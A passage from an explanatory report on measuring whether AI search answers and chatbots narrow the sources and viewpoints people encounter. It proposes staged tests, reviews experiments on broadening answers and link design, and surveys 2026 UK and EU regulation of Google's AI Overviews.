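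Outside researchers have extended this kind of test beyond the United States. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on six models that wrote just over 148,000 texts before Sweden's election. The texts covered 107 issues and 77 kinds of writing task, with three texts for each combination of model, issue and task. The researchers compared the stance of each text with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. This result is weak evidence about the range of views the models present, because a centrist answer can still leave most views out.

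Only one of these tests involves searching the web. In April 2026, Anthropic asked its models more than 200 election questions, each worded three ways, to see whether they searched, but it didn't assess which sources the searches returned. OpenAI excluded web search from its 2025 evaluation. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers readers to that evaluation and gives no newer scores.

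| Evaluation | Positions in answers (Stage 1) | Sources (Stage 1) | Differences between users (Stage 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, mainly US politics | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2025, and its 2026 successor | Yes, mainly US politics | No | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | No | Only whether the model searches | Three wordings, no user profiles |
| Chalmers University of Technology, 2026 | Stance only, Swedish politics | No | No |

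None of these evaluations covers Stage 3 or Stage 4. The closest public examples of Stage 3 are Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment and *The Washington Post*'s test of its own search box.

### Stage 2: a hundred people ask the same thing

Stage 1 can't detect whether an assistant gives everyone the same few points. Suppose a question has eight reasonable positions, and each of 100 users gets an answer that covers four of them. This could happen in three ways:

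- Everyone gets the same four positions, and the other four reach nobody.
- Left-leaning users get one set of four and right-leaning users get the other. The group receives all eight, but each side hears mostly from itself.
- The four positions vary from user to user in a way that has nothing to do with their politics. The group again receives all eight, and most people hear from both sides.

Each person's view range is the same in all three cases. Counting the positions that reach the whole group identifies the first case but can't separate the other two. To tell those two apart, the developer has to check whether a user's profile predicts which positions the user gets.

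The developer should vary one input at a time. For each question, it could collect 100 answers to one wording from blank accounts, 100 to different wordings from blank accounts, and 100 to one wording from accounts with different histories. The first set measures chance variation, and the other two show what wording and personal history add. The wordings should come from users who have agreed to share them, because a model asked to invent 100 versions may produce 100 similar ones. Real accounts are better than invented profiles, which might lack saved details like those that shaped ChatGPT's answers in the nutrition diaries.

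The comparison group is 100 results pages for the same wordings, counted only to the depth that people usually read.

A test with 100 questions and 300 answers to each produces 30,000 answers, but the sample size is closer to 100 because answers to the same question resemble each other. The margin of error therefore has to reflect the number of questions. Tannenbaum drew random sets of questions 10,000 times, keeping all the comparisons for each question together, to see how much the result moved. Stored copies can cause a similar problem. Two days of Tannenbaum's data were identical, possibly because a system had saved the earlier output, so Tannenbaum didn't treat them as separate evidence.

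### Stage 3: hide the answer from some users

A holdout is a random group of users who don't get a feature that everyone else has. On a search engine, they would see the results page without the AI answer. On a chatbot, they could see a list of links to the pages the model retrieved, with excerpts, instead of an answer. This is the first stage that measures what people do, and it provides the baseline that the definition of narrowing requires.

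The developer would record three things:

1. How many distinct sources each person opens in a month, leaving out shops, banks, email and the like.
2. How many follow-up questions each person asks, and how many of them look for the other side.
3. Which positions people remember. Everyone looks up the same contested topic, then lists the main views on it a day later and again after two weeks, without looking anything up.

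Developers should keep results for sources and views separate. People who get AI answers might open fewer pages but remember more views, and averaging the two results would hide both changes.

A result that isn't statistically significant shouldn't count as a pass, because a company could then pass by running a test too small to detect narrowing. Suppose the holdout group opens 20 distinct sources a month and the AI group opens 19.5, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −1.8 to +0.8. The difference could be zero, but it could also be a loss of 1.8 sources, or 9%. Under the 5% rule, the assistant hasn't passed, and the developer needs a larger test.

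The developer should assign groups at random by user rather than by search, and keep each person in the same group throughout the test and on every device. If each search were assigned separately, the same person would see AI answers on some searches but not others, and could carry habits learned from one kind of page to the other.

The analysis also has to treat a person's searches as related, since someone who likes opening links will do so repeatedly. If each person makes m searches, and the correlation between one person's searches is ρ, the equivalent number of independent searches is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 1,000 people, 50 searches each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 50,000 searches carry about as much information as 8,500 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would make the reported margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

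Agarwal and Sen calculated from pilot data that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. A test that measures which views people recall in a survey would probably need a larger sample, because recall varies for many more reasons than clicks do.

A company's own logs miss visits outside its product, so they can overstate or understate narrowing. Suppose people with AI answers open three sources on a topic in the product, and people without them open five. If the first group then opens three more through another search engine and the second group opens one more, both have opened six. Alternatively, both groups might open five sources in the product while those with AI answers stop visiting a newspaper they used to read every morning, a loss the logs would not show.

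The developer should ask some people in each group for permission to record their browsing on their phones and computers, both inside and outside the product. Agarwal and Sen reduced unseen visits by requiring participants to use Chrome as their only browser, but this excludes people who read in several browsers, and a desktop extension still misses browsing on phones. Even full tracking misses books and conversations, so a short diary would also be useful.

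A developer should analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they find a way around the assignment. In the browser experiment, many people sent to AI Mode left it. If a developer drops such people from the analysis, the groups are no longer comparable.

### Stage 4: follow people and pages for months

A month is too short for people to forget how to look for sources or for a community to settle on the same arguments. To measure these slower changes, the developer needs a panel of a few thousand people surveyed repeatedly, with some of them in the holdout for the whole year. Every two months, panel members would write a few sentences on several contested topics without help from AI. Researchers would then count the distinct arguments and sources in random groups of equal size. People inside and outside the holdout live through the same news, so an election that gets everyone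 talking about one subject won't look like an effect of the assistant.

If the developer randomly assigns individuals, people without the assistant will still read articles and hear opinions from people who have it. Through this contact, the assistant could make everyone more alike, and the test would find no difference between the two groups. The developer could avoid this by assigning whole schools, workplaces or towns, but would need many of them. A test with ten schools in each group has a sample of 20, however many pupils they have.

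The developer should also check whether AI text feeds back into later answers. It can ask the assistant the same questions every month and use detection software to estimate what share of the cited pages are AI-generated, but the software would miss articles that people wrote based on a chatbot's answers. To find those, the developer can look for unusual mistakes or orderings of items that first appeared in the assistant's answers. If they later turn up on pages the assistant cites, it is probably using its own output as a source.

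Saving the web pages retrieved for those questions allows a more informative test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average answer covers this many of eight positions:

| | Last year's pages | This year's pages |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| This year's model | – | 4.8 |

From one year to the next, users would see the number of positions fall from 5.0 to 4.8. This small drop would hide a larger loss, because the change in the pages removed 0.6 positions and a better model restored 0.4. The developer could then trace the lost positions to find out whether copied AI answers had crowded them out or the public debate had moved on.

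### Guarding against false improvements

An assistant can raise its score for range in ways that make its answers worse for users, such as citing ten weak websites, giving a fringe theory its own paragraph, or writing three times as much. At every stage, the developer should count a wider range as an improvement only if accuracy, source quality and false balance don't worsen by more than a margin set in advance.

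OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a method for testing accuracy that developers could adapt. OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported a factual error and checked whether the new model made any error, and whether it repeated the reported one. A developer could do the same with conversations in which users had complained that an answer left out a point of view.

The same document describes a way to correct for padding. Long answers tend to score higher on OpenAI's health tests because they have more chances to include what the graders are looking for. In the version for professionals, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Longer answers also have more chances to mention different positions, so developers measuring coverage of positions should adjust for length or compare answers of equal length.

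To assess source quality, people should open a sample of the cited pages and check who wrote them and whether they support the answer. Developers should score false balance separately, using a measure such as the share of settled questions on which the assistant presents a rejected claim as still open.

Developers should keep these scores separate. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports on a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so developers can't tell from it whether their chatbot needs better facts, fairer wording or different sources.

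### What outside auditors need

Outsiders can run Stage 1 today because Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions for its test. But a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so an independent auditor should keep a second set of questions secret. Auditors should test the app that people use, since a model reached through a programming interface may lack the app's instructions, which Anthropic found can noticeably affect even-handedness.

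The later stages are much harder without the company's help. Outsiders can't see which pages the model read and rejected, or switch off AI answers on people's phones. Aral and colleagues propose several ways to give researchers more access:

- AI companies would publish quarterly figures for each country and topic, including how often AI answers appear, how many sources they cite, how often people click on them, and what kinds of site get the visits.
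- Regulators would require the dominant companies to publish audited "Answer Engine Transparency" reports that use common methods.
- Researchers would get "safe-harbor access", with interfaces built for independent audits, where a company's terms of use now restrict them.
- Governments would pay for independent panels to repeat the same audits regularly, much as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods.
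- Companies and researchers would run randomized tests together. Where companies refuse, researchers could use events such as a feature's launch in some countries before others.

The quarterly figures would be useful, but click rates alone could miss narrowing. The reports should therefore also include the number of distinct sources per user and the effective number of sources for groups of equal size. Companies can calculate both without revealing what any individual read.

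Joint experiments need more privacy protection, because people's questions can disclose illnesses, debts and political views. Researchers could write analysis code that runs on the company's computers and outputs only group totals. They would also need a contract that lets them publish whatever they find. Aral and colleagues urge scientists with privileged access to negotiate for results they can publish, so that the companies being evaluated don't own the evidence.

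## Which changes to assistants widen the range?

A developer whose assistant fails these tests can change what the system retrieves, how the model writes its answer, or how the product displays its sources. Regulators can force some of these changes. Most remedies affect only one kind of range, and one that shifts people's beliefs may do nothing for the number of sources they open. The table runs roughly from the best evidence to the weakest:

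| Change | What moved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the AI answer | Outside clicks per search, from 0.38 to 0.61 | Two-week randomised experiment on real searches |
| Broaden the results or the answer | Beliefs | Four randomised experiments, each in one sitting |
| Ask people beforehand to imagine the opposite search | Beliefs, partly | One randomised experiment |
| Ask people to search again | Nothing | One small randomised experiment |
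| Add or improve links | Trust in the answer; the effect on sources opened is unclear | Experiments on trust, comparisons between products |
| Make the model's output more varied | The range of ideas in a group, sometimes | Experiments on metaphors, essays and uses for objects |
| Require opt-outs or a minimum number of links | Not known yet | New rules and proposals |

Hiding the AI answer is the surest way to get people to open more pages, but Google is unlikely to do it, and people who would have opened nothing would lose the summary. A milder change is to show the links first and the AI answer only on request. That might recover some clicks, since AI Overviews seem to take few clicks from websites when they appear lower on the page.

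### Broader results and broader answers

In their last four experiments, Leung and Urminsky let people choose their own search terms and varied the results they saw. In one, 333 people wrote a search term about caffeine and health. A custom search engine then showed each person Google's results for their own term, for caffeine's benefits, for its risks, or for both benefits and risks. People who saw results about benefits ended up with the most positive views of caffeine, followed by those who saw both. People who saw results about risks, or results for their own term, had the most negative views. The terms people chose had evidently turned up mostly risks.

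The other three experiments compared a narrow version with a broad one. Two were about how thinking ability changes with age, and in those a higher number means a more positive view of ageing. The last column is calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Belief after narrow version | Belief after broad version | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results on age and thinking | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
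| Search results on caffeine, half of them broadened | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
| Chatbot answer on age and thinking | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

The caffeine result is the least reliable. Google's feed stopped supplying results partway through, so the researchers recruited fewer people than planned and no longer count the experiment as preregistered.

The chatbot experiment matters most for AI answers. Each participant wrote a question and got a ChatGPT reply of up to about 250 words. The narrow version told ChatGPT to give the most relevant and accurate answer, while the broad version told it to give a balanced view, with pros and cons and several perspectives. This short instruction, which any developer could add in an afternoon, moved beliefs about as much as rebuilding a page of search results did.

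People rated the broad and narrow versions about equally useful and relevant in all four experiments. The chatbot experiment had nearly 800 people, enough to rule out a large loss of usefulness but not a smaller one of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Each person saw only one version and might have judged it differently if they had seen both side by side.

Broadening everyone's results in the same way could also narrow the collective range. In the caffeine experiment that mixed results from two searches, each person saw five results for their own term and five for "caffeine health risks and benefits", the same second search for everyone. Suppose 100 people's own terms each bring up ten pages that nobody else gets. With ordinary search, the group sees 1,000 pages. With mixed results, it sees 500 of those plus the five shared ones, or 505. Real caffeine searches overlap much more,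 so the loss would be smaller, and a developer could reduce it further by drawing the shared half from a larger pool of pages.

### Is the new belief a better one?

Leung and Urminsky measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. This is a problem in the chatbot experiment because only the instructions for the narrow answer asked for accuracy. If ChatGPT followed both sets of instructions well, people given the broad answer may have moved away from the more accurate answer.

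Balanced information also tends to lead people to a middling view, whatever the truth is. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people's ratings of caffeine averaged 5.06 after a search for its benefits, 3.51 after a search for its risks and 4.43 after a search for both. A middling view is reasonable for caffeine, which has both benefits and risks, but it would be badly wrong on whether vaccines cause autism.

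The broad answer about age and thinking probably helped. Mental speed tends to decline with age, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold up much longer, so an answer that mentions only decline is incomplete. But the shift in average belief can't confirm that the answer helped, since a chatbot that flattered old people would have shifted beliefs in the same direction.

A better test would ask specific questions with known answers, such as whether vocabulary usually shrinks between the ages of 30 and 60, and count the correct answers. It would also include settled questions as a control. A good broad version should improve people's answers on the mixed topics without changing their answers on the settled ones.

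The average also doesn't show whether people who disagreed at the start came closer together. The best evidence on that is still the earlier caffeine experiment, in which a shared search brought people only slightly closer.

### Leaving it to the user

Perhaps people could broaden their own searches, so companies wouldn't have to decide what people should see. Leung and Urminsky tried this in two ways.

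In a first experiment, 130 people looked up caffeine in their own words, and half of them were prompted to do a second search. If the second search had helped, final beliefs would have depended less on initial ones. The correlation between the two was higher with a second search (0.73) than without one (0.58), though the difference could be due to chance. People who don't notice that their first search was one-sided have no reason to make the second one different.

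Asking people to reflect worked better. The researchers told 431 people to search for either caffeine's benefits or its risks. Before the search, they asked half of them to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite search term. The other half got the same question only after rating their beliefs. The belief ratings of the benefits and risks groups differed by 0.87 points when the question came before the search and by 1.67 points when it came after the ratings.

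The prompt roughly halved the effect of a one-sided search without adding any sources or views to the results. People seem to have discounted what they read. They knew that somebody else had chosen their search term, which probably made this easier than if they had thought of it themselves.

A "Search Broadly" button would take less effort, and 84% of 101 people surveyed said they would be interested in one. But saying so in a survey takes no effort, and the people who would use the button regularly are probably those who already look for opposing views.

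Aral and colleagues suggest a "two-click rule", under which people would open at least two primary sources behind any AI answer before making a decision about health, money, law or civic life. They want schools, hospitals and courts to adopt it as policy. A hospital could enforce the rule, which would directly increase the number of sources opened, but nobody can enforce it at home. The failure of the second search suggests that one of the two sources should come from someone who disagrees with the answer.

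In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, adding links to a chatbot's answers or having it disagree with the user didn't clearly help either.

### Links that people might open

Agarwal and Sen recommend making source links much more prominent and testing page designs that keep a real path to the original content. In their data, links inside AI Overviews get so few clicks that doubling those clicks would recover only about an eighth of the visits that websites lose to AI Overviews.

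Larger gains may be possible in other settings. Readers of *The Washington Post*'s AI answers followed the citations far more often, but they had already chosen to visit a newspaper, whereas many of Google's users only want a quick answer.

More links could even reduce checking. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment, run by two of them, in which links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education and those who didn't work in technology. Someone who sees nine links may reasonably assume the answer is well supported and open none of them. A test of link design should therefore measure trust as well as clicks.

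Aral and colleagues also want claim-level citations, which link every substantial claim to the exact passage that supports it. These would make errors easier to catch, which is reason enough to add them given how often cited pages fail to support the text beside them. But they have little to do with range, because an answer could link every claim to the right sentence of the same encyclopedia article.

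Labels for disputed claims are more promising, because they show readers that another view exists. Aral and colleagues say that such labels, along with highlighting that shows how confident the model is, have been shown to reduce overreliance without slowing people down. They cite experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which AI search halved the time people took but led them to accept its mistakes. People who accept fewer mistakes don't necessarily see more views. A developer could test whether the labels also lead people to more views by showing them to a random half of users. The label would probably work better if clicking it brought up the opposing case instead of a general warning.

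Google's changes to links could widen or narrow the range. It has added links to its AI answers, and its Preferred Sources feature lets people choose news outlets they want to see more often. That may well bring those outlets more visits. But a person who chooses three newspapers with the same politics will see a narrower range of views, so a rise in clicks on preferred sources wouldn't be evidence that the range had widened.

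### More varied output from the model

Developers can also try to make a model's answers less alike. The crudest method is to raise the randomness setting, which produced a lot of gibberish along with the variety in Dong and Yakura's experiment on metaphors. A more careful method is to change the training to reward the model for good answers that differ from its other good answers. Changing the training makes sense because models' answers tend to become more uniform during the training that makes them helpful.

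Another method needs no retraining. The developer asks the model for several answers and the probability of each, because a request for one answer usually brings back the most typical one. Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a reactor, and the model gives these five replies:

| Reply | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Build it, because it emits little carbon | 0.40 |
| Build it, because it gives steady power | 0.25 |
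| Build it, because it brings jobs | 0.15 |
| Don't build it, because it costs too much | 0.12 |
| Don't build it, because of the waste | 0.08 |

Measured by N₁, the effective number of arguments is 4.3, but that of positions is only 1.6. If all five replies had supported the reactor, the number of positions would have been 1, no matter how varied the arguments were. A developer who wants to widen the range of views therefore has to count positions as well as arguments.

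The method's effect also depends on what users see. If the assistant shows each person one of the five replies at random, the group sees all five, which widens its collective range. But each person reads one argument for one side, and a fifth of them read only the case against. This design suits a group of people who each need an idea for a story. For a public debate about a reactor, it is clearly better to show everyone all five replies. This widens each person's range because they learn of both sides, though they all read the same list.

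The probabilities also need care, because the model generates them and they may match neither the share of people who hold a view nor the strength of the evidence for it. On a settled question, picking replies at random according to these probabilities would be harmful. If the model gave a false reply a probability of 0.05, one user in twenty would get it.

Using several models could help more than trying to get varied answers from one. In the study of Overton coverage by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, eight models together covered far more viewpoints than the average model did. An assistant that merged their answers might cover nearly as many, although a merged answer could give each view too little space for the people who hold it to feel represented. In writing, however, giving people two AI assistants instead of one had no clear effect on how alike their essays were, and the safer advice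 is still to let writers come up with their own ideas.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Asking for "diverse" answers backfired in Peterson's test, while the prompts that worked, including Leung and Urminsky's, asked for a specific kind of variety, such as pros and cons or counterarguments.

### What regulators have done so far

Britain has the most detailed rules. On 3 June 2026, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed obligations on Google that mostly came into force on 3 December. According to the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must:

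- let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers and out of AI training, without pushing those pages down in ordinary results;
- give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers;
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach them.

By 3 March 2027, publishers will be able to withhold individual pages from AI answers in search. The rules that allow this cover AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, and are due to last until October 2030.

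The notice mentions "source diversity" once, as a factor to weigh alongside user experience and "design aesthetics" when crediting sources, but sets no minimum. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, reports that many respondents wanted stricter standards, such as a duty to make credits prominent. Google replied that the draft rules might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, and that publishers could end up with fewer clicks. The CMA kept the duty but dropped its plan to define which sources make a "significant contribution" to an answer, and it declined to prescribe a design.

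The opt-out could narrow the range of cited sources in the short run. Suppose an AI Overview would have drawn on ten pages, but the publishers of four opt out. Google can cite the remaining six or fill the gaps with pages that ranked lower. Agarwal and Sen warn that AI answers may get worse if many high-quality publishers withhold their work. The argument for the opt-out is that publishers who can refuse are in a stronger position to demand payment, which could keep more of them in business.

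That works only if publishers can refuse, which is hard for one publisher to do alone. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*, adds that new deals with Google prevent publishers, presumably those that sign them, from opting out of AI indexing.

The European Commission is asking the same question as part of an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition rules. Google made its opt-out available worldwide in June. The Commission then asked publishers whether they planned to use it and what would persuade them to, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their answers were due on 28 August. The Commission was still taking evidence at the end of October, when five French publisher groups filed a complaint, according to *Google faces EU complaint from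 five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

The French complaint draws on the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, long after most other countries got them. Because of this delay, researchers could compare what people in France opened before and after the launch with what people opened in a country that already had AI Overviews. To measure narrowing, they would need to count distinct sites, not just total visits.

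Other measures address Google favouring itself or shutting out rivals. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own shopping, flight, train and lodging services more favourably. If these measures work, people may see a wider range of commercial sites. They could also affect AI answers, which use Google-owned content more often than ordinary results do.

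Competition between assistants may widen the collective range more than any rule about links, because different assistants cite such different pages. Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reports that a July order also requires Google to share search data. Opening Android should help people use a variety of assistants, but sharing the data may partly offset that benefit if rivals use it to produce results more like Google's.

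Aral and colleagues would go further than any of these rules. They propose diversity quotas, so that AI answers rely less on a few sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. For subjects such as public health and emergencies, they also propose a "link-out floor", a minimum number of varied source links that users can see without scrolling. No trial has tested either proposal.

The floor would change little for most AI Overviews, which already have plenty of links, but it would matter for answers that have none. It would raise the number of sources cited, though the low click rates suggest it would hardly affect the number people open. The proposed public reports wouldn't widen the range directly, but they would show whether the other measures had. Britain's rules give each publisher figures about its own pages, which are much less useful for that purpose.

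### Weak sources and false balance

Google's complaint about irrelevant and unreliable sources is self-interested, but the problem is real, because an assistant that has to cite ten sites must include the tenth best. Aral and colleagues address part of this by restricting their quotas to reliable sources. Someone still has to decide which sources are reliable, and the ratings used in their audit left out most sites. If unrated sites didn't count towards the quota, the quota would exclude many of the small sites it was meant to help. Checking a site's author, evidence and funding when it first comes up would be fairer than relying on a list, but would take more work.

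Broader answers also risk false balance. Leung and Urminsky accept that broadening doesn't help someone who wants the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower, and that it can backfire where misinformation is common. Suppose 10 people in 100 search for evidence of the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, and eight of their ten results are false pages, while the other 90 ask neutrally and get none. If the search engine then fills half of everyone's list from a broad search that includes one false page, the 10 believers might see five false pages instead of eight. But the other 90 would each see one, so the number of people exposed to the claim would rise from 10 to 100.

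Developers could broaden answers only on contested questions, but they will sometimes misjudge which questions are contested. Treating a contested question as settled only leaves the answer as narrow as it would have been anyway, while treating a settled question as contested presents a falsehood as a respectable opinion. When a developer is unsure, its assistant should therefore state the evidence plainly and explain why some people disagree, without giving both sides equal space.

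### Who asked for the other side?

The paternalism objection is that adults can decide what they want to know. Someone who asks for the risks of caffeine has asked a clear question, and a company that adds the benefits is trying to improve that person's beliefs without permission. The company also chooses which other views to include. Leung and Urminsky's experiments make the worry more concrete, because participants didn't know that the software had broadened their results.

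One reply is that no setting is neutral. Ranking pages by how closely they match the question is also a choice that affects what people believe, and Leung and Urminsky describe it as a default towards narrow search. Another reply is that few people seem to want confirmation. Only 5% of participants in the larger search experiment and 7% in the chatbot experiment said they had written their query to support what they already believed. If the rest were being honest with themselves, a broader answer gave them more of what they were looking for.

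These replies justify offering the other side, but not hiding the change from users. An assistant can answer the question as asked, then add a short, labelled section on what the question left out, with a setting to turn it off. The person with a heart condition gets the risks first and in full. Some people will turn the section off, and the developer should count them. A high count would be better evidence of what users want than usefulness ratings from people who didn't know they had a choice.
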